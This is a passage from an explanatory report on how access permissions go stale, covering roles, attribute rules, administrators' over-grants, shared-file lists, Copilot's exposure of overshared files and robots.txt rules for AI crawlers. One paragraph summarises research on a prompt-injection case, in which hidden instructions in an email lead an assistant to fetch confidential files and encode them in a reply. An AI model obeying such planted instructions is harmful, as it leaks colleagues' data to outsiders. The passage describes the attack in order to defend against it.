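The vendor's customers seem to have managed with far fewer roles. The counts may be accurate, but a vendor has little reason to publish its least successful projects, and neither paper describes in detail what the roles contained.

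The number of roles is also a poor measure of the maintenance work. Users at Bank A had ten roles each on average, so there were about 300,000 entries linking users to roles. Dresdner Bank aimed for one role per employee and allowed at most four, so it can't have had more than about 160,000 entries. Bank A had less than a third as many roles but at least 140,000 more entries to keep correct. Software can create many of these entries automatically, but only if someone maintains the rules that assign the roles.

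### What roles save

The fullest estimate of the savings comes from O'Connor and Loomis's study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had published the first formal model of RBAC in 1992 and wanted to know what the public had gained from its work, so it had a stake in the result. The researchers surveyed managers of access systems in the summer of 2010, with help from professional organizations and technology blogs. More than 150 organizations gave enough information for the economic analysis. People who had invested in roles were probably more likely to answer.

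Managers reported how long administrators needed for four common tasks with and without roles. The averages, in minutes, were:

| Task | With access-control lists | With roles |
|---|---|---|
| Give a new user existing permissions | 12.4 | 6.9 |
| Change a user's permissions | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Give an existing user new permissions | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Remove a user's permissions | 7.6 | 4.7 |

For a financial company with 10,000 employees, O'Connor and Loomis valued these minutes at only about $24,000 a year. New employees and those who had changed jobs also got their permissions 6.6 hours sooner on average, which was worth another $298,000. The largest saving, about $1.1 million, came from technical staff and business managers spending less time maintaining and reviewing the access policy. One respondent explained that managers can understand a role named after a job but not the name of a mainframe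 transaction.

Introducing roles cost an average of $241 per employee, or $2.4 million for the same company, and typically took 18 months. Most of the cost was staff time spent working out the roles and deciding who should have them. With total savings of $1.4 million a year, the company would recover the cost about 20 months after the roles were fully in use.

Whether anyone removes a person's permissions at all matters much more than the three minutes saved in removing them. O'Connor and Loomis cite a trader at the French bank Société Générale who still had back-office permissions that the bank should have removed, and whose fictitious trades ended in a loss of €4.9 billion. Kern writes that employees often collect access rights as they change positions, until nobody knows which ones belong to an old job. With roles, an administrator can remove everything that came with the old job in one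 step. This is an advantage over individual permissions, particularly for people who change departments and keep the same account.

However, nobody in these studies counted over-grants before and after a company introduced roles. O'Connor and Loomis discussed security benefits but didn't quantify them, because the benefits varied too much between companies. The evidence that roles save work is therefore much better than the evidence that they leave fewer people with excessive access.

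### Do roles stay stable?

A role can go stale even if the list of people who hold it is accurate. If tellers stop using a program and no one removes it from the teller role, every teller keeps access to it, and new tellers get it too. O'Connor and Loomis call this permission drift and note that employees can still accumulate dangerous combinations of permissions, "now with the efficiency of roles".

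Some roles are stale from the start because companies often create them by role mining, in which software searches existing permissions for groups of users with similar access. If all 40 tellers at a bank have an obsolete permission, the software will treat it as part of the job. O'Connor and Loomis recommend involving people who know the work, which takes longer but produces roles that others can understand.

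Reorganizations also cause difficulty. Dresdner Bank's old assignments automatically became invalid when its structure changed, but Schaad and colleagues report that adapting the system to such changes took major administrative effort. Mergers, outsourcing and new partnerships can change what a role should contain.

Condori Fernandez, Franqueira and Wieringa (2012) surveyed practitioners for *Report on the Survey of Role-Based Access Control (RBAC) in practice*. They invited 3,801 people through LinkedIn groups and mailing lists, and 28 of them, or 0.74%, completed the questions about RBAC. Most of the 28 had worked with roles as consultants or system architects. With so few answers, the percentages are weak evidence about companies in general, as the researchers acknowledge, but the respondents' disagreements are still interesting.

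The respondents disagreed about whether roles and their permissions stay stable. For company-wide systems, 11 thought that frequent changes could make roles overwhelming to manage or lead to excessive access, and 7 disagreed. But 21 out of 24 agreed that roles make it simpler to audit who has which permissions in these systems.

They were less enthusiastic about hierarchies. About a third thought hierarchies were little used in company-wide systems, while a fifth thought they were widely used, and 83% agreed that people who misunderstand inheritance can give users too much or too little access. Kern favored hierarchies but recommended no more than three or four levels.

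In the same survey, 58% thought that companies made little use of RBAC for company-wide systems. O'Connor and Loomis estimated that 41% of employees at large American organizations had at least some permissions through roles in 2009. These findings are compatible, because a company can use roles for its accounting software and individual permissions for everything else. Many organizations in the NIST study mixed roles with access-control lists. Managers told the researchers that some users and permissions would always be too expensive to fit into roles, and one organization had created so many roles that maintaining them had become an unexpected burden.

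### Rules over attributes

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces the 240 roles with rules that compare facts about the user with facts about the file. A rule might allow employees to open a file if their department and region match the file's and their grade is at least as high as the file requires. When the company opens a seventh region, the rule still works unchanged. The loan clerk who covers for a southern colleague needs a second region on their record for two weeks instead of a new role.

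An organization can also combine roles with attributes, such as an employee's branch. Kern describes roles with parameters. A single "teller" role, for example, could have a blank for the branch, which the system would fill in for each person. Several respondents told Condori Fernandez and colleagues that mixtures of roles and attributes were becoming more popular. Dresdner Bank's separate check of an employee's branch was an early example.

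With attributes, the company has fewer rules to maintain but has to keep the attribute values correct. Its 1,200 employees have three values each, or 3,600 in total, and most of these can come from the personnel database. If it also has 50,000 files, each labeled with a department, a region and a minimum grade, there are 150,000 labels to keep correct. A program can fill in many of them when it creates a file, but somebody has to correct them when a file's purpose changes. If the personnel department is a month late in recording an employee's move from north to south, the employee will have the wrong access under every rule that mentions region, but correcting that one value will fix the access under all of them.

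The meaning of an attribute can also change. O'Connor and Loomis warn that different parts of an organization may define the same attribute differently. The personnel department might use "region" for the office that pays an employee, while the access rules use it for the region whose customers the employee serves. If the department then moves everyone's payroll to the northern office, it will give the whole company access to northern files without changing any access rule.

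Attribute rules are also harder to audit than roles. An auditor can read a list of people who hold the teller role, but needs a program to test attribute rules against every employee to find out who can open a file. The answer may also depend on the time of day or where someone is working. O'Connor and Loomis add that a company may need many rules, which are difficult to analyze together.

### Permissions from relationships

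Attributes are an awkward way to limit doctors to their own patients' records, because treating a patient is a relationship between two people rather than a fact about one. Relationship-based access control stores such relationships as links and derives permissions from them. If a doctor is linked to a patient and the patient is linked to a medical record, a rule can allow doctors to read the records of patients they treat.

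Google's Zanzibar works in a similar way. It can record that a user belongs to a group, that the group may view a folder, and that the folder contains a document. From these records, it can determine that the user may read the document.

Suppose a hospital has 200 doctors who treat 50 patients each. With plain roles, it might need 200 roles with access to 50 patients' records each, or 10,000 permissions. If access is based on relationships instead, it needs one rule giving doctors access to their own patients' records, and 10,000 links between doctors and patients. There are just as many facts to keep up to date, but the hospital already needs to know who is treating whom to arrange appointments and send test results. If the access system uses the same information, recording a change of doctor also updates the permissions.

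Relationship-based access only works if someone also records when a relationship ends. If nobody records that a treatment is over, the doctor keeps access to the former patient's record. Changing a relationship can also have unintended effects. An employee who moves a document to another folder to tidy up may give a new group of people access to it without opening the permission settings.

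## What administrators do when access is wrongly denied

With firewall lists and roles, users usually complain quickly about a wrongful denial but rarely about excess access. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Multiview*, describe the same pattern on servers, and Xiang (2021), in *Detecting Access Control Misconfigurations with Change Validation*, explains that open access doesn't block anyone's work. Excess access may go unnoticed until someone abuses it. Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009), in *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, cite a study of 49 insider attacks in which 59% of the attackers were former employees and 43% still had authorized access at the time.

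### How a repair widens access

Shen and colleagues describe a case, based on a real one, in which a graduate student called Alice is helping with applications for 2021. The applications for all years are in one folder on a web server, and the server's central settings let only the staff group open it. When Alice complains, the administrator can do one of three things:

1. Write a new rule that lets Alice open the 2021 folder.
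2. Let Alice open the whole applications folder.
3. Add Alice to the staff group.

Suppose there are ten years of applications and staff can also open 40 other folders. The first repair gives Alice no extra access, the second gives her access to nine extra folders, and the third to 49. Alice is equally happy with all three. The second is less work than the first, because the administrator doesn't have to write a separate section for 2021. Under the third, Alice's access also keeps growing, since she will be able to open any folder that someone later shares with the staff.

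When another volunteer arrives next year, the administrator will probably do whatever worked last time. Even the first repair grants too much access once Alice stops helping.

Attached permissions widen in much the same way. On Unix-like systems, every file and folder has its own permissions, and to read a file, a program also needs permission to pass through each folder above it. In another of Shen and colleagues' examples, a web server cannot show a page because it lacks this permission on one folder. The administrator could grant the web server permission on that folder alone. But many people don't know which folder is causing the problem, and people on online forums commonly suggest a command that lets every user read, change and run everything from the home folder down.

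The first repair often doesn't work, and the administrator tries another. *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (Shen, 2022) describes a case in which a user couldn't download a video from a file server, and the server's log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator opened the file to everyone on the machine, then changed its owner, then removed a setting that limited who could log in to the server. None of these changes helped, because a different setting was blocking all files whose names matched a certain pattern.

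Two of those three attempts gave more people access without solving the problem. The administrator should undo them, but once the user has the video, no one is complaining to prompt that cleanup. The attempts affected both kinds of rule, since the first two changed permissions attached to the file and the third changed the server's central settings.

### Xu and colleagues' 486 cases

The main measurement of how often administrators respond to a wrongful denial by granting too much access comes from Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* They studied 486 cases from online forums and mailing lists where administrators ask each other for help. A correct fix had to allow only the expected access, but in 38.1% of the cases (about 185) the fix allowed more. According to Shen, many of these fixes switched off a whole layer of protection,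 so that anyone could reach the data.

Xu and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to trial and error. They argue that a fundamental reason is poor feedback from the software, since administrators who can't find out why a system refused a request have to guess. They also examined the messages programs produce when they refuse access, and found that many programs leave out useful information they could give. Shen and Xiang both say that administrators are also under time pressure, because the person asking for access usually needs it to do their job.

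The standard Xu and colleagues used is fairly lenient for studying stale rules. A repair that was exactly right on the day it was made counts as correct, even if the person it was for left a month later.

Requests for help on public websites are also an unrepresentative sample of administrators' work. In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2026) studied 316 such posts, from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, about making systems harder to attack. They point out that anyone can sign up, so some of those asking may be fairly new to the subject, and that people don't post about problems they can solve themselves or that seem too trivial. They identified 65 posts from a professional setting and 17 from a private one, but for 139 they couldn't tell. Posts may also leave out technical facts. To test their own software, Shen and colleagues collected 186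 posts about refused access, but had to discard 74 that gave no concrete cause they could reproduce.

The 38.1% figure comes from forum cases, so it's hard to say whether the share of bad repairs in companies is higher or lower. Difficult cases are more likely to end up on a forum and to end in guesswork, which would make 38.1% too high. On the other hand, an administrator who opens everything to everyone at the first attempt has no reason to ask for help, so the sample misses that mistake completely. Forums can also spread bad repairs. In one case about the Apache web server, the answer with the most votes was to disable its access control altogether, and it's impossible to know how many readers did so.

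Still, even a much lower rate would matter if nothing removed the mistakes. An administrator who dealt with 50 wrongful denials a year and over-granted in 38% of them would create 19 new over-grants a year, or 190 after ten years. If a yearly review removed half of the over-grants that existed at the time, the number would eventually settle at 38 just before each review and 19 just after it.

The real number would probably grow more slowly, because each excessive grant prevents some later denials. Once Alice is in the staff group, she'll seldom need to ask for anything again. Complaints therefore become rarer as access gets broader, so an administrator can't treat a month with few complaints as evidence that the rules are right.

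### Better messages

If administrators over-grant because they don't know the cause of a denial, then telling them the cause should help. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, tested this with a tool called SECLOG. They began by looking through the code of five widely used server programs for every place where the program refuses access. Shen's dissertation gives the figures:

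| Program | Refusals with no log message at the default setting | Existing messages that don't identify who made the request |
|---|---|---|
| Apache (web server) | 35.4% | 88.7% |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 22.2% | 73.5% |
| vsftpd (file transfer) | 14.1% | 96.7% |
| NFS-Ganesha (file sharing) | 64.7% | 37.5% |
| ProFTPD (file transfer) | 43.2% | 100% |

The percentages count places in the code, some of which refuse far more requests than others. But the messages that exist can also be too vague to act on. Apache, for instance, gives the same error whether it refuses a request because of the request's type, the network address it came from or a setting in the server's environment.

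Most of the missing details were already available in the same part of the code that checked the permission, so the developers could have included them with little effort. SECLOG reads a program's source code, finds the places where the program refuses access without recording anything, and lists the information that a message there could contain. In ten server programs, it identified 380 new messages and added details to 550 existing ones. Shen and colleagues sent 114 of these to the programs' developers, who had accepted 70 by the time of publication.

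They then gave 32 administrators six real problems with vsftpd and PostgreSQL, some with the original messages and some with the improved ones. The administrators made 27 insecure repairs with the original messages but only one with the improved messages, which also helped them find the cause in 64.2% less time on average. Most of the 27 mistakes seem to have come from not knowing what was wrong, as Xu and colleagues had suspected, and few of these administrators seem to have knowingly traded security for convenience.

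### Smaller repairs

An administrator who knows the cause still has to choose among several repairs, as in Alice's case. Multiview, the other system that Shen, Shan and Zhou published in 2023, works out the options. It makes an isolated copy of the server, so that experiments do no harm, and then proceeds in three stages:

1. It switches individual checks off and on and repeats the refused request each time, to find out which rules are responsible.
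2. It tries different ways of loosening those rules, for example by giving the user another role, allowing another action, or adding an exception for one folder. It discards any option that grants more than necessary.
3. It tests other requests before and after each remaining change, and lists everything else that the change would allow.

Multiview defines "more than necessary" by comparing what different settings allow. Let R(c) be the set of combinations of user, action and object that the server allows under settings c. If c₁ and c₂ both solve the problem and R(c₁) is a subset of R(c₂), then c₁ is at least as safe and Multiview drops c₂. In Alice's case, it keeps the rule for the 2021 folder and drops the rule for the whole applications folder. Sometimes neither set contains the other. For example, adding Alice to the staff group gives her access to many folders, while letting all volunteers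 into the 2021 folder gives many people access to just that one. Which is better depends on what is in the folders, so Multiview leaves such choices to the administrator.

Shen and colleagues tried Multiview on 112 real cases from eight programs, and it diagnosed 89. They also gave five problems to 11 professionals and 9 graduate students. With Multiview's report, 2.0% of the repairs were insecure, compared with 44.0% without it, and the average time to find the cause fell by 62.0%.

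These improvements are very large, but the same small group of researchers designed both systems and ran both studies. If half of the 100 attempts in the Multiview study used the tool, the percentages correspond to 22 insecure repairs without the tool and one with it. The participants also had no impatient colleague waiting for access, and under more pressure some people might still pick the broadest option on the list.

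Both systems start from a denial, so neither deals with access that is already too broad. Multiview may add to the maintenance work, because the smallest repair is often an exception for one person and one folder. After ten years of volunteers, the server could have dozens of these exceptions. They would do less harm than ten former volunteers in the staff group, but someone would have to know which exceptions to delete.

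### Those who decide and those who edit

Bauer and colleagues' interviews help explain why that person is hard to find. They spoke to 13 people who managed access to buildings or files at two universities and three nonprofit organizations. The people who decided who should have access ("policy makers") were usually not the ones who changed the settings ("policy implementers"). The policy makers knew what the rules should be but typically couldn't see the settings, and the implementers often couldn't tell whether the settings they saw were still right.

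Six interviewees recalled not being told about staff changes that should have changed access. One of them, a network administrator whom the study calls Ralf, disabled accounts as soon as he heard that someone had left. Colleagues would then complain because they had been letting a replacement use the old account. Here too, nobody had complained while the departed employee's account was still open.

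The implementers also disliked exceptions, which were hard to manage and easy to forget, and four tried to ban them. Ralf gave each project group a shared folder. If two members wanted to keep something from the rest, he might make another folder once, but not five times. David, the administrator at a security-minded organization, refused to put any exceptions into the door card system, so the guards kept a separate list of people they could let into particular rooms. This kept the central policy simple but moved the exceptions to a second list that somebody also has to maintain.

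Once a month, David also sent every policy maker a list of who had access to their areas. Two recipients told the researchers that they reviewed these lists only once or twice a year. When they did, they occasionally found people who shouldn't have had access.

### Finding access that nobody complains about

Bauer and colleagues suggest letting policy makers edit their own part of the rules, which would bring a central policy closer to permissions attached to objects. They mention an earlier experiment in which people using a more flexible system wrote stricter rules that suited them better. But one of the university departments in the interviews already let people set permissions on their own files. Its administrator, Fred, often found that the listed owner of a folder had left the university, and he had to ask an assistant who had taken over.

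Moving a rule between a central list and a folder therefore changes who can recognize a mistake, but it doesn't by itself alert that person to excess access.

Software can warn administrators about some access changes. Xiang built a kind of test program, called an ACTEST, that lists the requests a change in settings would newly allow or block, as SecGuru does for firewalls. In one ready-made website package, a rule meant to hide copies of the database from the public blocked files ending in ".sql" but not the compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz", which contained user data and administrators' account details. The tests found 168 security holes across 72 such packages. When Xiang wrote, the maintainers had confirmed 25 of them and fixed 19.

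Xiang's other tool, P-DIFF, searches a system's access logs for changes that have already taken effect. It detected 76% to 100% of the changes in five real systems, and 89% of its alerts were correct on average. A Wikipedia administrator would have had to check only 25 alerts for 111 million requests.

Both tools depend on a change in what the system allows. When Alice stops volunteering, the server allows exactly what it allowed the day before, so neither tool has anything to report.

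The people Bauer and colleagues interviewed did have two ways of noticing such cases. One was that people could see who was in a room. A few times a year, Kevin, who managed the doors of a university department, received an email asking whether someone had access to a room, because somebody had just seen them there and was unhappy about it. With files, people can't see who has gained access unless they read the logs.

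The other approach was to let access end by default. David entered students and other temporary staff with an end date, and the system removed them automatically. Sometimes a person's plans changed, nobody told David, and the person found a door locked. That is a nuisance, but the person complains and an administrator can fix the date. Without an end date, someone who left without David being told would have kept their access.

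An end date works equally well on a central rule and an attached permission. It could also work for AI agents, if an agent that is denied access reports the denial instead of trying to work around it. But end dates create more denials for administrators to fix. If administrators respond by setting the next end date ten years ahead, the access will again outlast the need for it without anyone complaining.

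## Shared files whose owners set the permissions

Google Drive, Dropbox and Microsoft's SharePoint mostly close the gap Bauer and colleagues found between the people who decide about access and the people who edit the settings. Each file can have its own list of who may open it, and whoever wrote the file can usually change that list. These are close to the best conditions for keeping an attached permission up to date, so if the lists still go stale, putting a rule next to the thing it protects isn't enough to keep it current.

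### What is left after a project

Suppose Nadia is planning an exhibition at a museum and keeps 60 files in one shared folder. She adds a freelance designer to the folder by name. The files inherit the folder's access list, so this one entry covers all 60 files and any she adds later. She also adds the museum's eight-member exhibitions group. For the printers, she creates a link to the floor plan, which anyone with the link can open.

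The accountant needs only the budget, so Nadia gives that file its own permission list. In SharePoint, the new list starts as a copy of the folder's list, so the designer is on both. Later changes to the folder's list don't affect the file's list.

When the exhibition closes, nobody's access changes:

| Way of sharing | Who still has access | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's entry on the folder | The designer | Someone deletes the entry |
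| Exhibitions group | Its members, including people who join for later exhibitions | Someone takes the group off the folder, or removes a member from the group |
| Link to the floor plan | The printers and anyone they sent it to | Someone switches the link off, or it expires |
| The budget's separate list | The accountant, the group and the designer | Someone edits this list too |

The last row is easy to miss. If Nadia tidies up by removing the designer from the folder, the designer loses access to 59 files but keeps access to the budget.

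The link works much like a capability, since anyone who has it can open the file. Nadia can't see who has the link, but she can disable it for everyone at once. She can't revoke an email attachment, which people often send instead when sharing settings get in their way.

If Nadia leaves the museum, an administrator will probably close her account, which ends her access but not that of the designer, the group or the printers. Files in her personal storage may disappear with the account unless a colleague takes them over. Files on a shared site stay there with all their permissions, even though the only person who knew why the designer was on the list has left.

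### Do owners change the lists?

In *How users use access control*, Smetters and Good (2009) analyzed more than ten years of records from the document-sharing systems of a corporate workplace. Employees rarely changed who had access, but the settings they chose were quite complex. They also belonged to more access and email groups than people in earlier studies had reported.

Smetters and Good describe this as users rarely needing to change access. That may be true of many files, because a file that inherits the right list from its folder needs no attention. But a list that is still right and a list that nobody has looked at look the same in a record of changes. Nadia's folder would appear there as one that needed no changes. The finding about groups suggests another difficulty, because people who underestimate how many groups they belong to probably don't know everything they can open either.

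To find out whether old permissions are still right, someone has to ask the owners. In 2018, Khan, Kanich and other computer scientists showed 100 Dropbox or Google Drive users ten files each from their own accounts. They asked whether the user remembered storing each file and what the user wanted to do with it now. If others had access to the file, they also asked about the sharing.

The participants had forgotten about half of the files. Once reminded, 83% wanted to delete at least one of the ten files, but only 13% wanted to stop sharing at least one. The 13% is a share of all participants, including any whose ten files were private. It is also probably too low for whole accounts, since someone with thousands of files might have found an unwanted permission among the rest. Even so, these owners cared much more about deleting files than about correcting who could see them.

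The vast majority of people who wanted files removed mainly wanted the space back, according to UIC Engineering's *Clearing the Cloud*, though Kanich had expected their reasons to be security and privacy. Kanich also mentions documents that former colleagues can still open years after they stopped needing them. A person who deletes such a document to free up storage also ends the unneeded access. Employees whose company pays for the storage have less reason to delete old files.

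Most of the effect in this experiment came from the reminder, and few owners get one. *Helping Users Automatically Find and Manage Sensitive, Expendable Files in Cloud Storage* describes an attempt to automate such reminders. After 17 interviews, the researchers had 108 long-term users label files from their accounts "keep", "delete" or "protect", to train a program to pick out the files worth asking about.

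### When an assistant does the searching

A forgotten permission used to do little harm if nobody came across the file. AI assistants make it much less safe to rely on files going unnoticed. Microsoft 365 Copilot combines language models with an organization's files, emails and meeting transcripts, and *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that more than a million companies use it. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches everything the employee has permission to open, and the language model uses the relevant material to write an answer.

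The search returns only files that the person asking is allowed to open. In one design Microsoft describes, the search index stores the permitted users and groups with each document and filters the results accordingly. An assistant built this way grants no new permissions, but it makes existing ones much easier to use.

Suppose someone once shared a spreadsheet of salaries with "Everyone except external users", a built-in SharePoint group that makes a file visible to the entire organization, as Microsoft explains. The number of people who find it in a year is roughly

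number of people with access × chance that each one finds it

If each of 5,000 employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of discovering the pay spreadsheet, there will be about one discovery every two years. If Copilot raises that chance to 1 in 100, because people ask about pay and the spreadsheet matches the question, there will be about 50 a year. These numbers are invented, but Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* also warns that overshared content comes up as soon as a question matches it.

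This had happened before on a smaller scale. Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) describes the uproar over Delve, an earlier Microsoft app that was very good at showing people sensitive documents they hadn't known about. Careless permissions, usually on whole sites, were the cause then too, and Copilot is even better at finding the files.

An assistant could help with the one-sided feedback that lets excessive permissions persist, because someone may be startled by an answer and report it. But a person who sees salaries in an answer isn't harmed by it and may not realize the file was supposed to be private, and the owner won't find out unless someone reports it.

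Employees may also be worrying about data leaving the organization rather than about which colleagues can open it. *A Qualitative Study of User Perception of M365 AI Copilot (2025)* reports that several staff at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, felt safe because their data stayed inside the organization. Another was struck to find that Copilot could reach their OneDrive folder, where Microsoft 365 keeps an employee's own files. Keeping data inside the organization doesn't stop colleagues from opening a spreadsheet that was shared too widely.

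Most figures on how often this goes wrong come from companies that sell products to fix it. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders. 29% said AI tools had surfaced sensitive data that the tools should not have accessed, although 93% were confident in their own governance (Salivio, 2026, *UK firms face AI data exposure despite Copilot confidence*). Concentric AI, a data security vendor, found that 16% of business-critical data was overshared, according to Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did*.

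Concentric AI also reported that Copilot had accessed almost three million confidential records per organization in half a year, based on data from its own customers (TechRadar, 2025). That count is weak evidence of stale permissions because it includes legitimate access, such as a finance director asking Copilot about the company's accounts. ShareGate's 29% is more relevant, but respondents could have answered "yes" whether they had one such file or thousands.

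### Answers that travel further than the file

Checking only the asker's permissions isn't always enough. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice, who uses an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. The assistant may read everything Alice can open, but Bob will read the reply. Bob can hide instructions in his original email that make the assistant fetch confidential material and encode it in innocent-looking text. The researchers found that this can succeed even if a person reviews both Bob's email and the draft.

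Their remedy is to let the assistant use only files that everyone in the exchange may open. They apply the same principle to models that a company trains further on its own documents, because a model might reveal any of those documents to any user. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie can all open the staff handbook, but only Alice and Charlie can open the budget. Alice and Charlie may use a model trained on both documents, but a model for all three may be trained only on the handbook.

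The files' access lists now also control who can use the model, so a mistake in a list affects access to both. If Bob is still on the budget's list because of an old project, he qualifies for the model too. If Charlie later loses access to the budget, the company has to revoke Charlie's access to the model or train another one without the budget.

Copies of permissions can also go stale. Microsoft (2026), in a comparison of Copilot with competing assistants, noted that connectors which copy SharePoint files into ChatGPT Enterprise or Gemini Enterprise use the permissions from the last synchronization. If an owner removes someone's access, the removal may therefore not take effect in those assistants until the next synchronization. Microsoft has an interest in this comparison, but the delay follows from keeping a copy.

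### Expiring links

An expiry date is the only remedy an owner like Nadia can apply without an administrator. If her link to the floor plan had expired the day after the opening, nobody would have had to remember to revoke it.

Murillo, Kramm and colleagues (2018), in *If I press delete, it's gone*, interviewed 22 people and consulted seven experts about deleting online data and letting it expire. They concluded that generic expiry periods don't seem to work and that people prefer periods they can control. The study was about data rather than links, and an owner who controls a link's expiry date can still set it too far ahead, just as an administrator can.

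Link expiry also removes only one kind of access. Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* gives an example of a folder that 40 people can open through a group, 10 by name and 20 through links. (Microsoft gives the total as 80, but these numbers add up to 70.) If all the links expire, up to 50 people still have access, including anyone who had a link but also belongs to the group.

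Administrators can influence which links people create. Microsoft recommends making links for specific people the default, instead of company-wide links, and hiding the "Everyone except external users" group from employees. But *Governance in the age of AI*, also from Microsoft, advises keeping company-wide links as at least a secondary option, so that employees don't have to add large groups instead. That seems sensible, since a link to one file is easier to switch off than a group's access to a whole site.

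Microsoft's IT department applies expiry more widely. Microsoft says its groups expire after six months unless someone confirms they are still needed. External memberships also need renewal, and the policy is for groups to have two owners. A central team sets these periods, but people who know the work decide whether to renew.

### Asking the owner to look

Owner reviews divide the work in a similar way. A SharePoint administrator starts with a central report on how many people can open each site. For compliance reasons, administrators can't see the details of individual files, so they email the site's owner a link to a more detailed list, which can put the most exposed items at the top. The owner removes outdated access and marks the review as complete.

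A review works only if the owner responds, and Microsoft's system shows it as "pending" until then. Owners may put it off, as some recipients of monthly access lists did, according to Bauer and colleagues' interviews. The review fails if the owner's email address is no longer valid, which is likely when the owner has left. But administrators can see the failure, and they can also set a minimum number of owners per site and have Microsoft's system send notifications when a site has fewer.

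The reports have gaps too. Some cover only links people created, or items they shared with everyone, in the last 28 days. These reports show new mistakes but not a link created three years ago. Another report covers all existing permissions, and administrators can start up to 1,000 reviews a month from it. At that rate, a company with 30,000 sites would need two and a half years to review each site once. Owner reviews don't cover OneDrive accounts.

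Microsoft also offers an automatic weekly check for overshared files, which it says covers the 100 most active sites by default. A forgotten project's site is unlikely to be among them, so a company has to set up its own check to find one.

### Limits on whole sites

Cleaning up thousands of permission lists takes time, and many companies want to use Copilot before they finish. Microsoft's early answer was an organization-wide list of permitted sites. Microsoft's *Announcing Restricted SharePoint Search* explains that Copilot then searches up to 100 sites chosen by administrators, plus material such as the user's own files and anything colleagues have shared with the user directly. Copilot can therefore still show users files that colleagues should not have shared with them.

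A later setting instead hides chosen sites from Copilot and company-wide search. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* says that permissions stay the same, so anyone who could open the salary spreadsheet before still can. In terms of the earlier formula, hiding the site reduces the chance of finding the spreadsheet but not the number of people with access. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change may not take full effect for over a week.

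Hiding a site also affects people who are allowed to use it. Microsoft warns that overusing the setting makes Copilot's answers less accurate because Copilot has less material to draw on. At first, users could still find files they had recently opened on a hidden site, but Microsoft has since announced that these will disappear from the results too. The setting applies to whole sites, and Satterfield (2025), in *How SharePoint Advanced Management Impacts Copilot Governance*, a note for the research firm Gartner, cautions that software architects may find Microsoft's tools too coarse.

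The list of hidden sites is itself a central policy that someone has to maintain. A site may stay hidden long after its owner has corrected the permissions, and an employee who gets an incomplete answer from Copilot may not know that a file is missing. Microsoft lets central administrators delegate the setting to the people who run each site, who must give a reason whenever they change it.

Microsoft's strongest limit restricts a site to named groups. Collab365's *Microsoft ties SharePoint cleanup tools to Copilot and agent readiness* notes that this works even when old links and permissions still exist. If the museum restricted Nadia's site to the exhibitions group, the designer and the printers would lose access at once, without anyone having to find their entries. So would the accountant, who might still need the budget. But the old entries would remain on the files, so if an administrator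 later lifted the restriction to let the accountant back in, the designer and the printers would regain access too.

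## Websites' instructions to AI crawlers in robots.txt

The owner of a website has to write rules for programs that strangers run, whereas someone who shares a SharePoint folder usually knows the people on its access list. Many of these programs are crawlers, which collect web pages for search engines and AI companies. A site can publish a text file called robots.txt that lists which pages each crawler may fetch.

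Each crawler announces a name, looks for the rules under that name in robots.txt, and is expected to follow them. Nothing in the file stops it from fetching a page anyway. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that RFC 9309, the standard for these files, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

Suppose the owner of a recipe site wants to keep the recipes away from the AI company Anthropic, and publishes this file:

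```
User-agent: anthropic-ai
Disallow: /

User-agent: Claude-Web
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two groups close the whole site to two Anthropic crawlers. The group with the asterisk applies to every crawler that has no group of its own. If Anthropic retires both crawlers and sends a new one called ClaudeBot, only the last group applies, so ClaudeBot may fetch everything except the drafts. The rules are attached to the site they protect, but they refer to crawlers by name, and the companies that run the crawlers can change those names without telling the site's owner.

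Naming a crawler can also widen its access by accident. If the owner adds a group for OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, with the single line "Disallow: /recipes/", GPTBot may now fetch the drafts, because a crawler with its own group ignores the asterisk group.

An employee who is wrongly denied access can complain, but a site owner who blocks a crawler by mistake may never learn why the site is missing from a search engine. Excess access is a little easier to notice here than elsewhere because crawlers use bandwidth. Sherwood News reported that AI scrapers downloaded 73 terabytes from one coding site in a month, which cost the site more than $5,000.

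### Anthropic's retired names

The recipe site's problem was common in 2024. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (2024) reported that hundreds of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" and "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot. Okoone's *Websites are blocking outdated Anthropic scrapers, missing new ones* lists Reuters.com and Condé Nast sites among them, and attributes the problem to owners copying outdated instructions into their files. Some of these rules may therefore have been out of date when the owners added them.

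Anthropic then told 404 Media that it no longer used the two old names and had configured ClaudeBot to respect rules written for them. This fixed hundreds of files without anyone editing them. But only the company that renames a crawler can make such a fix, and nothing in the robots.txt file shows that it has happened. A site owner who deletes the two names because they look obsolete would let ClaudeBot in.

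WrittenlyHub's *Anthropic Now Has Three Separate Crawlers. Your Robots.txt Needs a Rethink* explains that Anthropic's documentation now lists three crawlers. ClaudeBot collects training data, Claude-SearchBot builds a search index, and Claude-User fetches a page when somebody asks Claude about it. OpenAI has split its crawlers in a similar way. A rule that blocks only ClaudeBot is still right for an owner who objects only to training, but it is too narrow for one who wants to block all AI crawlers. Both owners have the same rule in their files, so no program could tell from the files alone which rule is out of date.

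### How current are the files?

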